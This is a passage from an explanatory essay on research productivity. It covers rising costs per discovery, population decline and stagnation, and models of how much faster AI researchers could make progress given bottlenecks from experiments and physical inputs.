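How much a civilisation gains from more of one input depends on how the inputs combine. Suppose research output is talent, resources and cooperation multiplied together, and each starts at 1. If one of them falls to a tenth, output also falls to a tenth, however plentiful the other two are. If output is instead the average of the three, so that each can make up for the others, it falls only to 0.7. Multiplication also increases the gain from improving all three at once. Raising each by half makes output about 3.4 times as large,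 compared with 1.5 times if output is the average.

The war provides a test of whether scientists' ability and their access to foreign research multiply or simply add up. If they multiply, losing access should reduce every scientist's output by the same percentage. With a 30% reduction, a scientist who publishes ten papers a year would lose three, and one who publishes a single paper would lose 0.3. If ability and access added up, both scientists would lose the same number of papers. Iaria and colleagues found that scientists with above-median productivity lost between 5 and 15 times as much output as the rest, which fits multiplication much better.

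Talent and opportunity seem to combine in a similar way. In Bell and colleagues' data, a high maths score raised a child's chance of becoming an inventor much more in a rich family than in a poor one. The displaced American mathematicians are another example, because extra talent adds less when the number of posts stays the same.

The bombed German departments show that people can sometimes make up for a shortage. Scientists who lose a tenth of their rooms can share the rest, borrow equipment or work on theory for a while. They could not do this if they lost everything, and in some fields they could not do it at all. An astronomer without a telescope can work on other people's data, but still depends on someone else having a telescope. So the inputs probably substitute for one another when shortages are small and multiply one another's effects when shortages are large. For the same reason,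 a lack of laboratories might hold back even a vast number of machine researchers.

More of one input, such as money, can also change how people use another, such as teamwork. Wu and colleagues found that small teams funded by major government agencies were no more disruptive than large teams. Reviewers may prefer safe proposals, or scientists may feel bound to carry out the plan they were paid for. Or the agencies may choose small teams that already work this way.

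### How much faster could people go?

The largest untapped resource appears to be talent. Bell and colleagues' calculation suggests that the United States could have four times as many inventors, and the Olympiad medals suggest something similar for gifted mathematicians worldwide. Neither figure measures how much research effort the world could add, because some of the missing inventors would choose other work even if they had every opportunity, and others are already doing something as useful. But even half of that increase would be large, and it would not require changing the human brain.

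In the running example of the idea production function, doubling the number of researchers puts a civilisation about 17 years ahead. Quadrupling it, with the money and laboratories the researchers need, would put the civilisation about 35 years ahead, with 4^(1/3.1), or about 1.56, times the technology it would otherwise have had. If the number quadrupled suddenly, growth would at first jump from 1.3% to 5.2% a year. With a *λ* of 0.5 and a *β* of 1.55, growth would jump only to 2.6%, but the eventual lead would be the same.

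The gain would come slowly, because a nine-year-old who gets a better maths teacher today will not publish research for at least a decade, and universities would need time to create posts. A country can also recruit its unused talent only once. If research effort has to grow by 4% a year to keep technology growing at 1.3%, it quadruples in about 35 years, and after that there would be no unused talent left to recruit.

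Cooperation probably offers less. Most scientists have already regained the access to foreign research that their predecessors lost in 1914, and can read it within hours of its release. Iaria and colleagues think the main difficulty now is finding the best work among the millions of papers published each year. More money would help, judging by the NIH grants, but Azoulay and colleagues measured the effect of fairly small increases. If the budget doubled, the extra money would go to lower-ranked applications, and each dollar might achieve less unless there were also more good researchers.

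## Could progress run down if people remain the only researchers?

In the running example, technology grows by 1.3% a year only because research effort grows by 4%. If people do all the research, effort can't grow at that rate for ever. A country can move only so many of its people into research, and the world's population will probably stop growing this century. The size of the resulting slowdown would depend on how fast the research effort needed for each advance is rising.

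### The rising cost of an advance

Since the early 1970s, engineers have doubled the number of transistors on a computer chip about every two years, a trend known as Moore's law. Bloom and colleagues calculate that each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did at the start. The pace of doubling hardly changed, so research productivity fell by roughly 7% a year.

They found the same trend in farming and medicine. Between 1969 and 2009, research effort on corn and soybean seeds grew more than twentyfold, while yields rose no faster than before. Drug research grew about ninefold between 1970 and the mid-2010s, but the number of new drugs released each year less than doubled. *A Very Depressing Paper on the Great Stagnation* (2016), a summary of the results on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, adds that each new cancer trial is now associated with about an eighth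 of the benefit that a trial once was. Across the American economy, research productivity has fallen about 41-fold since the 1930s, and research effort has to double every 13 years to keep growth steady.

Part of this fall comes from how research productivity is defined. It is a percentage growth rate divided by research effort, so a team that keeps adding the same amount looks less and less productive. If plant breeders add 2 bushels an acre every year to a yield that starts at 100, the yield grows by 2% at first but by only 1% once it reaches 200. The economist Thomas Philippon argued in 2022 that economic productivity has grown by roughly constant amounts rather than constant percentages.

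Progress per researcher has fallen less when measured in absolute amounts instead of percentage growth, but it has still fallen. American productivity grew by about 1.5% a year over the seventy years in which research effort rose 23-fold. At that rate, the yearly gain was less than three times as large at the end as at the start, so each researcher added only about an eighth as much. *Is the rate of scientific progress slowing down?* similarly finds that many measures of progress per head have slowed while many measures of total progress have held up.

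### Fewer ideas, or firms that use them badly?

Productivity growth can also slow because firms make poor use of good ideas. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* disputes the popular view that a shortage of ideas is why productivity growth in rich countries began to slow about fifty years ago. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, tested that view by following the patents of every American firm over 45 years. They looked separately at how research leads to patents and how patents relate to growth.

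Firms now get more patents from each unit of research than they used to. Output per worker also tends to grow faster at firms whose patents grow faster, and this link has stayed fairly steady. But the growth in output per worker that remains after accounting for patents has declined. It might come from copying other firms or from competition that drives out badly run ones. If so, hiring more researchers would not restore it.

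However, the amount of invention in each patent can change. If firms had split each invention into more and more patents, at an increasing pace, patent counts would have risen without adding to growth, and the data would show much the same pattern. The results for chips and crops don't have this weakness, because transistors and bushels are physical quantities. Fort and colleagues therefore give good reason to doubt the 41-fold figure for the whole economy, but much less reason to doubt that advances have come to require more research in the industries where researchers can measure them directly.

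### The burden of knowledge

One reason advances might take more work is that researchers have more to learn before they can make one. Isaac Newton wrote that he had seen further by standing on the shoulders of giants. Benjamin Jones (2008), in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"*, remarks that one must first climb up their backs, and that the climb gets harder as knowledge grows. New researchers can study for longer, or they can learn a narrower subject and rely on colleagues who know the rest.

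The microprocessor, a computer's central processor on a single chip, is an example. Ted Hoff had the idea and developed it with Stan Mazor, but neither knew how to turn their plan into a working chip. One historian thought Federico Faggin was probably the only person in the world who knew how.

Jones tested the theory on American patents from 1975 to 1999, using a website of public records to find the ages of about 55,000 inventors. Inventors' average age at their first patent rose by 0.66 years a decade. The average team grew from 1.73 inventors to 2.33. He measured specialisation by how often people who invented alone switched fields between patents, and their chance of switching fell by about 6% a decade. These trends appeared in both companies and government laboratories, so they are not just a result of how universities train people.

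Jones also compared fields, estimating how much knowledge lay behind each patent by counting the earlier patents it cited, the patents those cited, and so on. Inventors with more knowledge behind their patents worked in larger teams and switched fields less often. Drug patents had an average of 2.91 inventors, while patents for amusement devices had 1.41. But inventors in almost every field got their first patent at about 29. Jones explains this with a model in which people avoid subjects that take longer to learn unless the rewards are higher. In the model, inventors end up studying for about the same time in every field, and those in more demanding fields learn a smaller part of their subject.

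The age data are the weakest part of the evidence, because Jones could find birth dates for only about a quarter of the inventors he searched for, and they were not a random sample. The trends are also too small to explain most of the fall in research productivity. If the starting age rises by 0.66 years a decade, inventors would start about four and a half years later after seventy years, which is an eighth of a career that runs from 29 to 65. The growth of teams matters more. If each inventor spends as long on a patent as before, patents per inventor fell by about a quarter in 24 years, or a little over 1% a year, while research productivity for the whole economy fell by about 5% a year. Narrower training may also make people less inventive in ways not captured by these measures.

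Jones's *Age and Great Invention* (2005) reports that people have also come to make their most notable contributions later in life and are productive for less of it. A post called *against the burden of knowledge* accepts that such trends fit the theory but rejects the theory. One reason to doubt it is that discoveries can make a subject easier to learn, so the burden grows only if new knowledge adds more to what students must learn than it removes. Johannes Kepler, for example, replaced the many circles of Ptolemy's astronomy with a single ellipse for each planet, and students no longer have to master Ptolemy first.

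### Papers and patents that disrupt less

In 2023 Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk published *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time*, a study of 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. They scored each work with a version of the disruption index, which is high when later papers cite the work but not the works in its reference list. The average score for papers fell by more than 90% between 1945 and 2010.

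The index is misleading when a database has lost a paper's references. Later papers can't be counted as citing the missing works, so every citation of the paper counts in its favour, and it gets the highest possible score of 1. In 2024 Vincent Holst and colleagues found many such papers in the data, especially older ones, and concluded that they caused most of the apparent decline. Park and colleagues replied in 2025 that a substantial decline remained after they excluded these papers. Longer reference lists, which distort comparisons of team size, also lower the scores of recent papers.

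Even the original study found that the number of highly disruptive papers published each year stayed roughly the same. Average disruptiveness fell because scientists published far more papers that were less disruptive. A civilisation with a steady supply of disruptive work has not run out of original ideas, although it now employs many more scientists to produce the same amount of that work.

### Weaker recruits and worse institutions

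The extra scientists may be less able on average than those who would have gone into research anyway. This would lower research productivity even if ideas were no harder to find. Suppose a field of 1,000 researchers takes on 22,000 more, each a tenth as productive as an original member. Output rises 3.2-fold while the number of researchers rises 23-fold, so output per researcher falls to about a seventh of its earlier level.

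The fall in American research productivity is too large to be explained entirely by newcomers being less able. If the newcomers had contributed nothing, growth would have stayed the same and research productivity would have fallen 23-fold. It fell 41-fold because growth also slowed. Bloom and colleagues' measure of research effort also adjusts for some of the difference in ability, since it counts someone on half the usual pay as half a researcher. Research also gained some very able people over the same period, as it became more open to women and to scientists from poorer countries.

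Badly designed institutions could also waste researchers' effort. Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso found in 2011 that biologists whose funder gave them long grants and tolerated early failure wrote many more highly cited papers than similar scientists on ordinary government grants. Better funding rules might therefore recover some of the lost productivity, but probably not most of it, because research productivity also fell at chip and drug companies, which do not depend on government grants.

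Progress need not slow just because each advance takes more effort. *Where I have landed on "ideas getting harder to find"* argues that people have also become better at finding ideas and have put more resources into the search, and that progress has sped up over the long run. Much of that increase came from population growth, so history is a poor guide to what would happen if the population stopped growing.

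### If research effort stopped growing

If research effort stays constant, the difficulty of finding new ideas, which the idea production function measures as *A*^*β*, goes up by the same amount every year. Growth after *t* years is then

*g*₀ ÷ (1 + *β* × *g*₀ × *t*)

where *g*₀ is the growth rate at the start. With growth of 1.3% and a *β* of 3.1, difficulty rises each year by about 4% of its starting level. After 25 years it has doubled, and growth has halved to 0.65%. After a century it is about five times as high, growth is down to 0.26% a year, and the stock of ideas has risen by about two thirds.

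The stock of ideas would take 188 years to double, compared with 54 years if research effort kept growing by 4%. The next doubling would take about 1,600 years and the one after that almost 14,000. Progress would never stop, so this is a soft limit, but people living during the third doubling might not notice any in their lifetimes.

### If research effort shrank

The economist Charles Jones, who developed the idea production function, has worked out what happens when the number of people falls. Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, assumes that everyone has some chance of finding an idea and that the population shrinks by a fixed percentage each year. The stock of ideas then rises towards a ceiling:

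*A*\* = *A*₀ × (1 + *β* × *g*₀ ÷ (*λ* × *η*))^(1/*β*)

Here *A*₀ is the stock today and *η* (eta) is the rate at which research effort shrinks. With a *λ* of 1 and effort shrinking by 0.5% a year, the ceiling is 9.06^(1/3.1), or about twice today's stock.

The ceiling exists because a steadily shrinking workforce can do only a finite amount of research. If effort falls by 0.5% a year forever, all future research adds up to only 200 years of work at today's level. The table compares the stock of ideas under constant and shrinking effort, with today's stock set to 1.

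| Years from now | Constant research effort | Effort shrinking by 0.5% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.68 | 1.59 |
| 200 | 2.04 | 1.79 |
| 500 | 2.68 | 1.99 |
| 1,000 | 3.32 | 2.03 |
| 10,000 | 6.93 | 2.04 |

The difference is small for the first century and becomes large only over many centuries. Shrinking effort leads to a hard limit, set by the number of minds rather than their nature. The undiscovered ideas could be within human understanding, but too few people would be left to find them.

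Charles Jones shows that a shrinking population puts a ceiling on income per person even if ideas never get harder to find (*β* = 0). In that case, if growth and population decline both start at 1% a year, income per person levels off at about 2.7 times today's. With estimates of *β* from real industries, it levels off only 60–90% above today's.

The height of the ceiling is uncertain because it depends on *λ* and *β* separately, not just on their ratio. With a *λ* of 0.5 and a *β* of 1.55, the stock of ideas in the running example would level off at about four times today's. In that case, researchers would be duplicating much of one another's work, so losing some of them would slow progress less. The model also assumes that people never forget what they have learned, which may be too optimistic for a civilisation with very few members.

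### Will there be fewer people?

Women worldwide had an average of five children in 1950 and now have about 2.2, according to the IMF's *The Debate over Falling Fertility* (2025). A stable population needs about 2.1. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* gives an 80% probability that the world's population will peak this century, up from about 30% in its estimates a decade earlier. Its central projection has the population reaching 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s.

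A newer projection puts the population peak three decades earlier than the UN's does. Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick (2026), in *Terra Incognita*, studied 236 countries since 1950 and concluded that fertility worldwide has probably already fallen below the level that keeps a population stable. They found that the fall has been greatest in low- and middle-income countries and among poorer and less educated women. IntelliNews' *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* reports their estimate that the population will peak at about 9 billion around 2056 and then fall, slowly at first.

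Research effort could keep growing for decades after the population peaks if a larger share of people became researchers. The population might also not shrink for ever. If it shrank by 0.5% a year, it would halve every 139 years and fall below 1% of its peak after a thousand years. Long before then, groups that have many children might come to make up most of the population. Charles Jones mentions the ultra-Orthodox community in Israel, where women have had more than seven children on average in recent decades. A long decline is therefore possible but far from certain.

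He also finds that, in his model, a society can keep growing in both population and knowledge if it raises its birth rate soon enough. If it waits too long, even the policy that is best by the model's standard does not restore that growth. For Our Posterity's *My Favorite Chad Jones Papers*, a blog post that counts population decline among the most important threats to humanity's future, explains that growth becomes too hard to be worth pursuing. It adds that this result assumes a planner who cares about average well-being and gives less weight to the future. A planner who also valued the number of people who get to live would have more reason to act.

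### Would a long stagnation be dangerous?

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill argues that stagnation could be dangerous as well as disappointing. He compares humanity to a climber on a cliff without ropes. A climber who stays still will eventually tire and fall, so the best hope is to reach the top. A civilisation might learn how to make dangerous viruses before it learns how to stop them from spreading. If progress then ended, people would have to live with the danger for as long as the stagnation lasted.

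Suppose, for illustration, that humanity faces a 0.1% chance of catastrophe each year until its technology reaches twice today's level. If research effort keeps growing by 4% a year, the doubling takes 54 years and the total risk is about 5%. With constant effort, it takes 188 years and the risk is 17%. If effort shrinks by 0.5% a year, it takes about 560 years and the risk is 43%. If effort shrinks by 1% a year, technology never doubles, because it levels off at 1.68 times today's level.

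Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell give an economic argument for the same conclusion. In their model, people spend more on safety as they become richer, so slower growth can prolong the most dangerous period.

These arguments depend on the danger lasting until technology removes it. Nick Bostrom calls a danger a "state risk" if it builds up for as long as people remain in a situation, such as owning nuclear weapons. A "step risk" comes from making a change, such as introducing a new technology, and taking longer over the change does not in itself increase the risk. If most of the danger comes from weapons that nobody has invented yet, stagnation postpones it and may prevent it. Slower change would also give governments more time to respond to each invention.

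A civilisation can also become safer without faster overall progress. It could put its limited research effort into vaccines and better ventilation, and avoid studying deadlier viruses. Stagnation would make this harder because there would be fewer new ideas of every kind, but the most useful protections might not need twice today's technology. MacAskill has a good case that ending progress at today's level would be risky. But nobody knows whether it would be riskier than continuing, because that depends on what people would go on to discover.

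### Raising research effort without machines

The simplest way to keep research effort growing is to recruit more of the world's unused talent. Developing countries add researchers as they grow richer, according to Marginal Revolution. A growing share of the people who could do this work live in Africa, which had 19% of the world's population in 2025 and will have 26% in 2050, the IMF projects. But the world, like a single country, can recruit its unused talent only once. Even if doing so could increase research effort tenfold, growth of 4% a year would reach that limit in about 58 years.

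Biological enhancement would instead try to make people more capable. In 2014 Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom estimated how much parents could raise a child's IQ by choosing among embryos from in vitro fertilisation, if scientists knew the common genetic variants that affect intelligence. Choosing the best of two embryos would add about 4 points on average, the best of ten about 11.5, and the best of a hundred about 19.

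A modest rise in average IQ can greatly increase the number of exceptional people. If every family chose from ten embryos and the spread of scores stayed the same, the share of people with an IQ above 145 would rise from about 1.3 in a thousand to about 13 in a thousand. Real genetic predictions are much less accurate than this calculation assumes. In 2019 Ehud Karavani and colleagues estimated that, with the genetic scores then available, choosing the best of ten embryos would add only about 2.5 points. Most parents may not want to choose their children this way, and children who were chosen would take about three decades to make their first inventions.

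Shulman and Bostrom also considered repeating the selection over several generations in a laboratory, by making eggs and sperm from the stem cells of the chosen embryos. They estimated that five rounds might add as many as 65 IQ points, with diminishing gains. Repeated selection might eventually produce minds outside the present human range, but nobody can tell from IQ points whether those minds would solve problems that people today cannot.

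## What would change if machines did the research?

Children selected as embryos this year would make their first inventions in the 2050s, whereas a company that has trained one machine researcher can make a second by copying files. MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that artificial minds would probably bring a century's progress in less than a decade. Several economists expect much slower progress, mainly because research involves more than thinking.

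### Human limits that machines need not share

Every human researcher has to learn a subject from the beginning, and the inventors in Benjamin Jones's data got their first patents at about 29. A developer trains a machine once and then copies it. In Romer's terms, a chemist's skill is a rival good, because a chemist working in one laboratory can't work in another at the same time. When a machine has the skill, copying makes it nonrival, like an idea, and only the computers that run the copies are scarce.

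Machines could also think faster. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, imagines millions of copies of a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works at 10 to 100 times human speed. At 100 times human speed, forty years of thinking would take less than five months. A machine also needs no sleep or holidays, so it could work about four times as many hours a week as a person working normal hours.

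*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that there are roughly ten million human researchers. A million copies of an AI as good as a typical researcher and ten times as fast would therefore do as much thinking as all of them if the copies ran only during working hours, and about four times as much if they ran around the clock.

People share knowledge slowly because they have to explain or demonstrate what they have learned. When one copy of a program learns something, its developers can copy the change to all the others. But copies that know the same things tend to have the same ideas and make the same mistakes. In Derex and Boyd's experiment, groups did worse when everyone could see everyone else's results, so the operators of a million copies would need to keep some of them apart.

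A machine that could relate twenty things at once in its working memory might see why a theory is true when no person could. People can hold about four chunks in mind, and the academics in Halford's study failed when five variables interacted. Extra copies and higher speed, by contrast, would only add more of the thinking that people already do.

### Speed, numbers and quality

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom distinguished three ways a machine could surpass people. A speed superintelligence does everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing group. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter, much as people are smarter than other animals.

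Making minds faster or more numerous helps when progress is limited by the amount of thinking done. But only a quality superintelligence could directly reach truths that need concepts no human mind can form. Vinge's sped-up dog, for example, thinks faster than other dogs but no better.

Bostrom adds that any of the three could eventually build the other two. A huge society of fast, human-like machines might never grasp a certain theory, but might design a mind that could. People might also design such a mind, though more slowly. Having more minds, or faster ones, could therefore lead to a better kind of mind, if one is possible.

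The AI researcher François Chollet doubts that the quality of thinking can improve much beyond that of the cleverest people. Noahpinion reports that he compares raising intelligence to making a ball rounder, which matters less and less as the ball approaches a perfect sphere. He thinks the cleverest people have not quite reached this limit, and that machines will gain mostly by escaping biological bottlenecks such as slow processing. If he is right, the argument from quality is much weaker, but the argument from quantity is unaffected. However, the ball is only an analogy, and nobody has measured how close human intelligence is to such a limit.

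### A century's progress in a decade

In the running example, technology grows by 1.3% a year, so a century's progress in a decade requires growth of 13% a year. If *λ* is 1, growth is proportional to research effort, so effort has to jump to ten times today's level. It then has to keep rising, because faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner. Over the decade, the stock of ideas grows by a factor of 3.7, and the difficulty of finding new ones grows by a factor of 3.7^3.1, or about 56. By the end, research effort has to be about 560 times today's level.

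Duplicated work makes the task harder. If *λ* is 0.5, raising growth tenfold takes 100 times as much effort. With a *β* of 1.55, which fits the same history, effort then has to grow another 56-fold, to about 5,600 times today's. If *β* stayed at 3.1, the total would be about 300,000 times today's. But with *λ* at 0.5 and *β* at 3.1, effort growing by 4% a year would have given long-run growth of only 0.65%, half of what the example assumes.

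Duplication reduces the benefit of adding researchers, but not the benefit of making them faster. If every researcher and every experiment ran ten times as fast, ten years of work would take one year whatever the value of *λ*. With a *λ* of 0.5 and a *β* of 1.55, a civilisation that needs 5,600 times as many researchers by the end of the decade could instead keep today's number and have them work 75 times as fast. Increasing the speed of machines therefore helps more than increasing their number, as long as their experiments can keep up.

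With a *λ* of 1, a constant research effort of 137 times today's would also bring a century's progress in ten years, most of it early on. An effort that started at today's level and doubled every year, ending about 1,000 times as large, would reach the same total.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also find that research effort would have to double roughly every year. They use a *λ* of 0.75 and a *β* of 2.4. For the steady path, they calculate that effort must jump 21.5-fold and then grow by 40% a year, which makes it 620 times as large after a decade. They compound this growth once a year, whereas compounding it continuously, as in the running example, makes effort nearly 1,200 times as large. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year, so it would fall far short of either figure.

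### How fast could machine research grow?

The number of machine researchers a company can run depends on how much computing power it has and how much each one needs. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated in March 2025 that the computing power for running AI models was growing about 2.5-fold a year. Models were also becoming cheaper to run. In late 2022, OpenAI charged $20 to process a million tokens (words or parts of words) with GPT-3.5. Less than three years later, a better model cost about 4 cents, a fall of roughly tenfold a year. Multiplying the two trends gives 25 times as many copies each year at a given level of ability.

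This growth makes little difference while machines do a tiny part of the world's research, but its effect soon becomes very large. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine starting with 100,000 machines as good as human experts, equal to 1% of the number of human researchers. The machines would match the human total in about 17 months if their number grew 25-fold a year, and in just under three years if it grew fivefold a year.

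The paper gives two scenarios for the decade after machines match people. In the conservative one, power shortages stop companies from training larger models, and AI does not speed up its own improvement. Each year, computing power for running models still doubles and efficiency rises 2.5-fold, so research effort grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold in ten years. In the aggressive scenario, research effort keeps growing 25-fold a year and ends about 100 trillion times as large.

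MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that even the conservative scenario would bring more than 300 years of progress in a decade, and the running example gives about the same result. To allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment, they suppose that a century's progress would take a 10,000-fold increase in effort instead of a 1,000-fold one. The increase in the conservative scenario is a thousand times larger than that.

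The margin is so large that the conclusion would hold despite fairly large errors in the growth rates. The number of tokens each problem takes matters more. If better machine researchers use far more tokens per problem, a fall in the price of a token will add fewer researchers than this calculation implies. The calculation also applies only once machines can do almost all the thinking that research requires, which MacAskill and Moorhouse consider likely within two decades. Most importantly, it treats progress as the product of thinking alone, although research also needs laboratories, materials and time.

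### The slowest task sets the pace

Suppose a project takes nine months of analysis and one month of laboratory work. If machines made the analysis instantaneous, the project would still take a month, a tenth of the original time. A more intelligent machine could shorten it further only by speeding up the laboratory work.

Economists call a similar problem Baumol's cost disease. Farming and manufacturing became so productive that their share of the economy shrank, while services that are harder to improve took up more of it. Growth may therefore depend on "what is essential and yet hard to improve", as Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019) write in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. They apply the same reasoning to the production of ideas. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* concludes from this that automating most research tasks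 would have a very different effect from automating all of them.

In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), Benjamin Jones models research as a large set of tasks and combines their outputs with a type of average that gives most weight to the lowest. A harmonic average seems about right for many fields. The ordinary average of 1 and 1,000,000 is about 500,000, but their harmonic average is about 2.

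In this model, infinitely capable machines can speed up research by at most

1 ÷ (share of today's spending that goes on the remaining tasks)²

About a third of research spending goes on equipment, buildings and other things besides researchers' pay. If everything in that third became infinitely productive, research would go 2.25 times as fast. It would speed up by a factor of 1.5 because researchers would no longer have to wait for those tasks, and by a further factor of 1.5 because the money saved would be spent on the remaining work.

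Machines achieve much more when they take over tasks that people do now. The table applies the formula to different shares of those tasks. Its last column shows how many years of ordinary progress a decade at the resulting speed would bring in the running example. This counts the speed-up as extra research effort, with a *λ* of 1.

| Human research tasks automated | Maximum speed-up | Years of progress in a decade |
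|---|---|---|
| None | 2.25 | 16 |
| 25% | 4 | 24 |
| 50% | 9 | 38 |
| 75% | 36 | 68 |
| 90% | 225 | 112 |
| 99% | 22,500 | 226 |

Even infinitely capable machines would have to take over about 87% of human researchers' work to achieve a century's progress in a decade. That estimate is optimistic because the table assumes that telescopes, buildings and chemicals also become infinitely productive. If half of today's non-labour spending went on things that AI could not improve, research could go at most 36 times as fast, even if machines replaced every human researcher. That would bring 68 years of progress in a decade, still far faster than anything in history.

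The strength of the bottlenecks is uncertain. Benjamin Jones cites his work with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, in which they used data from hundreds of fields to estimate that the harmonic average is about right for a typical field. But they studied differences between the people in research teams, not the effects of improving machines. If bottlenecks were somewhat weaker, so that the formula used a cube instead of a square, automating half of the human tasks would allow a 27-fold speed-up instead of ninefold.

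The history of computers also suggests that bottlenecks are strong. In a passage quoted in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), Charles Jones observes that an ordinary desk now holds about 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s. The people who work at those desks are not 100 million times as productive. Benjamin Jones's computer does in a minute a statistical calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, but economics has not advanced nearly that fast.

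But past computers did only some of a researcher's tasks. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) notes that computers can invert matrices extremely fast, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. An artificial mind would, by definition, make those decisions too. The record of computers is therefore a good guide to what better tools can do, but a poorer guide to what would happen if machines took over whichever intellectual task was slowest. It remains a good guide to physical tasks, which a mind in a data centre cannot do without robots or human assistants.

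### Can thinking replace experiments?

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, calls the belief that only a shortage of intelligence holds back progress "thinkism". In a 2017 essay he argued that intelligence is only one factor in progress. No mind, however clever, could work out how the human body ages just by reading the existing literature and thinking. That also takes experiments, and cells take time to grow and divide.

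Amodei accepts much of this. He thinks we should ask how much being smarter helps with each task, and lists five things that limit the benefit. The first is the speed of the outside world, since animals take time to grow and chemical reactions take time to run. The second is data. Particle physicists already have plenty of ingenious theories, but too few measurements to choose between them. The third is complexity, because even a very powerful AI could predict a chaotic system only slightly further ahead than today's computers can. The fourth is human constraints, such as the rules for clinical trials, and the fifth is the laws of physics.

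Amodei thinks that many of these limits weaken with time. An intelligent machine cannot make a mouse age faster, but it might invent a test on cells that makes the mouse unnecessary, or help to build a bigger particle accelerator. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, often a new tool or technique, drives more than half of the progress in biology, and believes that more talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. For example, biologists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes.

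The example supports Amodei's view that insight is sometimes the scarce input, but he chose it knowing how it turned out. Biologists knew of many other curious features of bacteria in the 1980s, and finding out which were useful would have taken experiments. Kelly must assume that most good experiments have to be done one after another at nature's pace, while Amodei must assume that cleverer researchers could choose much better experiments or run most of them at the same time.

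Suppose a drug takes four years to design and six to test. Instant design would cut the total from ten years to six, which is a modest gain. With enough money and volunteers, a company could also test a hundred drugs at once, and would get a hundred times as many results if the drugs were independent of one another. But if each drug had to build on the results of the last, the company could complete only one round of testing in a decade.

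In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse consider this problem using a more pessimistic equation, which they credit to the economist Phil Trammell. In it, growth rises only with the logarithm of research effort, because machines soon run out of tasks they can do in parallel. A ten-million-fold increase in effort then raises growth more than tenfold, from 1.5% to 19.6% a year, but only by the end of the decade. If effort grows steadily, growth averages about 10.5%, so the decade brings only 70 years of progress at the original rate. The equation also leaves out the rising difficulty of finding ideas, so the true figure would be lower still.

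MacAskill and Moorhouse give several reasons why experiments might matter less than this suggests. Machines could design better experiments, reanalyse old data and use simulations in fields such as materials science. People, and later robots, could run many more experiments in parallel. MacAskill and Moorhouse also argue that overall progress depends on the average field rather than the slowest, so mathematics and computer science could produce a century's progress even if medicine did not advance.

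Benjamin Jones disagrees with this last point because he expects bottlenecks between fields as well as within them. Suppose half of all fields advance 20 times as fast as before and the rest do not speed up. The ordinary average is 10.5 times the old rate, but the harmonic average, which gives slow fields more weight, is only 1.9 times. The right average depends on what progress means. Living standards need food, housing and medicine together, so slow fields hold them back and the harmonic average fits better. Knowledge adds up across fields, so a great advance in mathematics counts even if medicine does not speed up. MacAskill and Moorhouse count both as progress, but their argument is stronger for knowledge than for living standards.

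### Would self-improvement keep paying?

In the aggressive scenario, machines speed up their own growth by improving the software they run on. Suppose they double its efficiency in a year, so twice as many copies fit on the same computers. If the next doubling requires twice as much work, it also takes a year. If it requires three times as much, it takes 18 months and the process slows down, but if it requires one and a half times as much, it takes nine months and the process speeds up. MacAskill and Moorhouse think there is a roughly even chance that progress would accelerate in this way.

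In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), the philosopher David Thorstad disputes the stronger claim that self-improvement would continue until machines were many times more intelligent than people. He thinks that improvements would get harder to find, that a single bottleneck would be enough to slow the process, and that machines would run short of energy and materials. His evidence for the first point includes the rising cost of keeping up Moore's law.

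Rising difficulty alone does not show that AI self-improvement would fizzle out. In chip-making, the research effort needed per doubling rose 18-fold over about 21 doublings, so each needed only about 15% more work than the one before. Self-improvement slows down only if each doubling needs more than twice as much work as the one before. Chip-making is an imperfect comparison, because new chips require new factories as well as ideas, and improvements to AI software might get harder much faster.

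Thorstad has a better argument about quality. Exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in chess ratings, weather forecasts and predictions of how proteins fold. The best chips have 33 million times as many transistors as in 1972, and he finds it implausible that computers have become 33 million times as intelligent. If intelligence grows so slowly with computing power, a machine far beyond human ability might need an impossible amount of computing power.

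This is much less of a problem for the argument from quantity, because twice as much computing power can run twice as many copies, however intelligent each one is. A century's progress in a decade needs nine or ten doublings of research effort, but no intelligence beyond that of the best human researchers. Thorstad allows that diminishing returns may not severely threaten research that goes only a little beyond current knowledge. The conservative scenario does not need machines to improve themselves, but it does assume that efficiency will rise about 10,000-fold in ten years by some means.

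### Intelligence or culture?

Another objection is that people owe their success less to individual intelligence than to knowledge accumulated over many generations, as Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). In 1861 the explorers Burke and Wills died in the Australian interior, weakened by hunger, although they were eating nardoo, a fern that local Aboriginal people lived on. The Aboriginal people used an elaborate method of preparation to make it safe. The explorers were intelligent and had every reason to work out the method, but did not.

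If intelligence did so little for the explorers, it might also do little for a machine. This objection holds only if the machine would also lack the knowledge it needed. But a machine that learned from human writing would start with a large part of human culture. It would still lack whatever nobody has written down, such as the feel for an experiment that a student picks up by working beside an experienced chemist.

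Henrich's argument might even favour machines if enough of them worked together. In his model, skill grows faster when there are more learners. People take years to learn what the last generation knew, but machines could pass on an improvement within hours. The argument therefore counts against one brilliant machine outdoing a civilisation by thinking alone, but much less against a large group of machines doing so by testing ideas and learning from one another.

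### How fast can organisations change?

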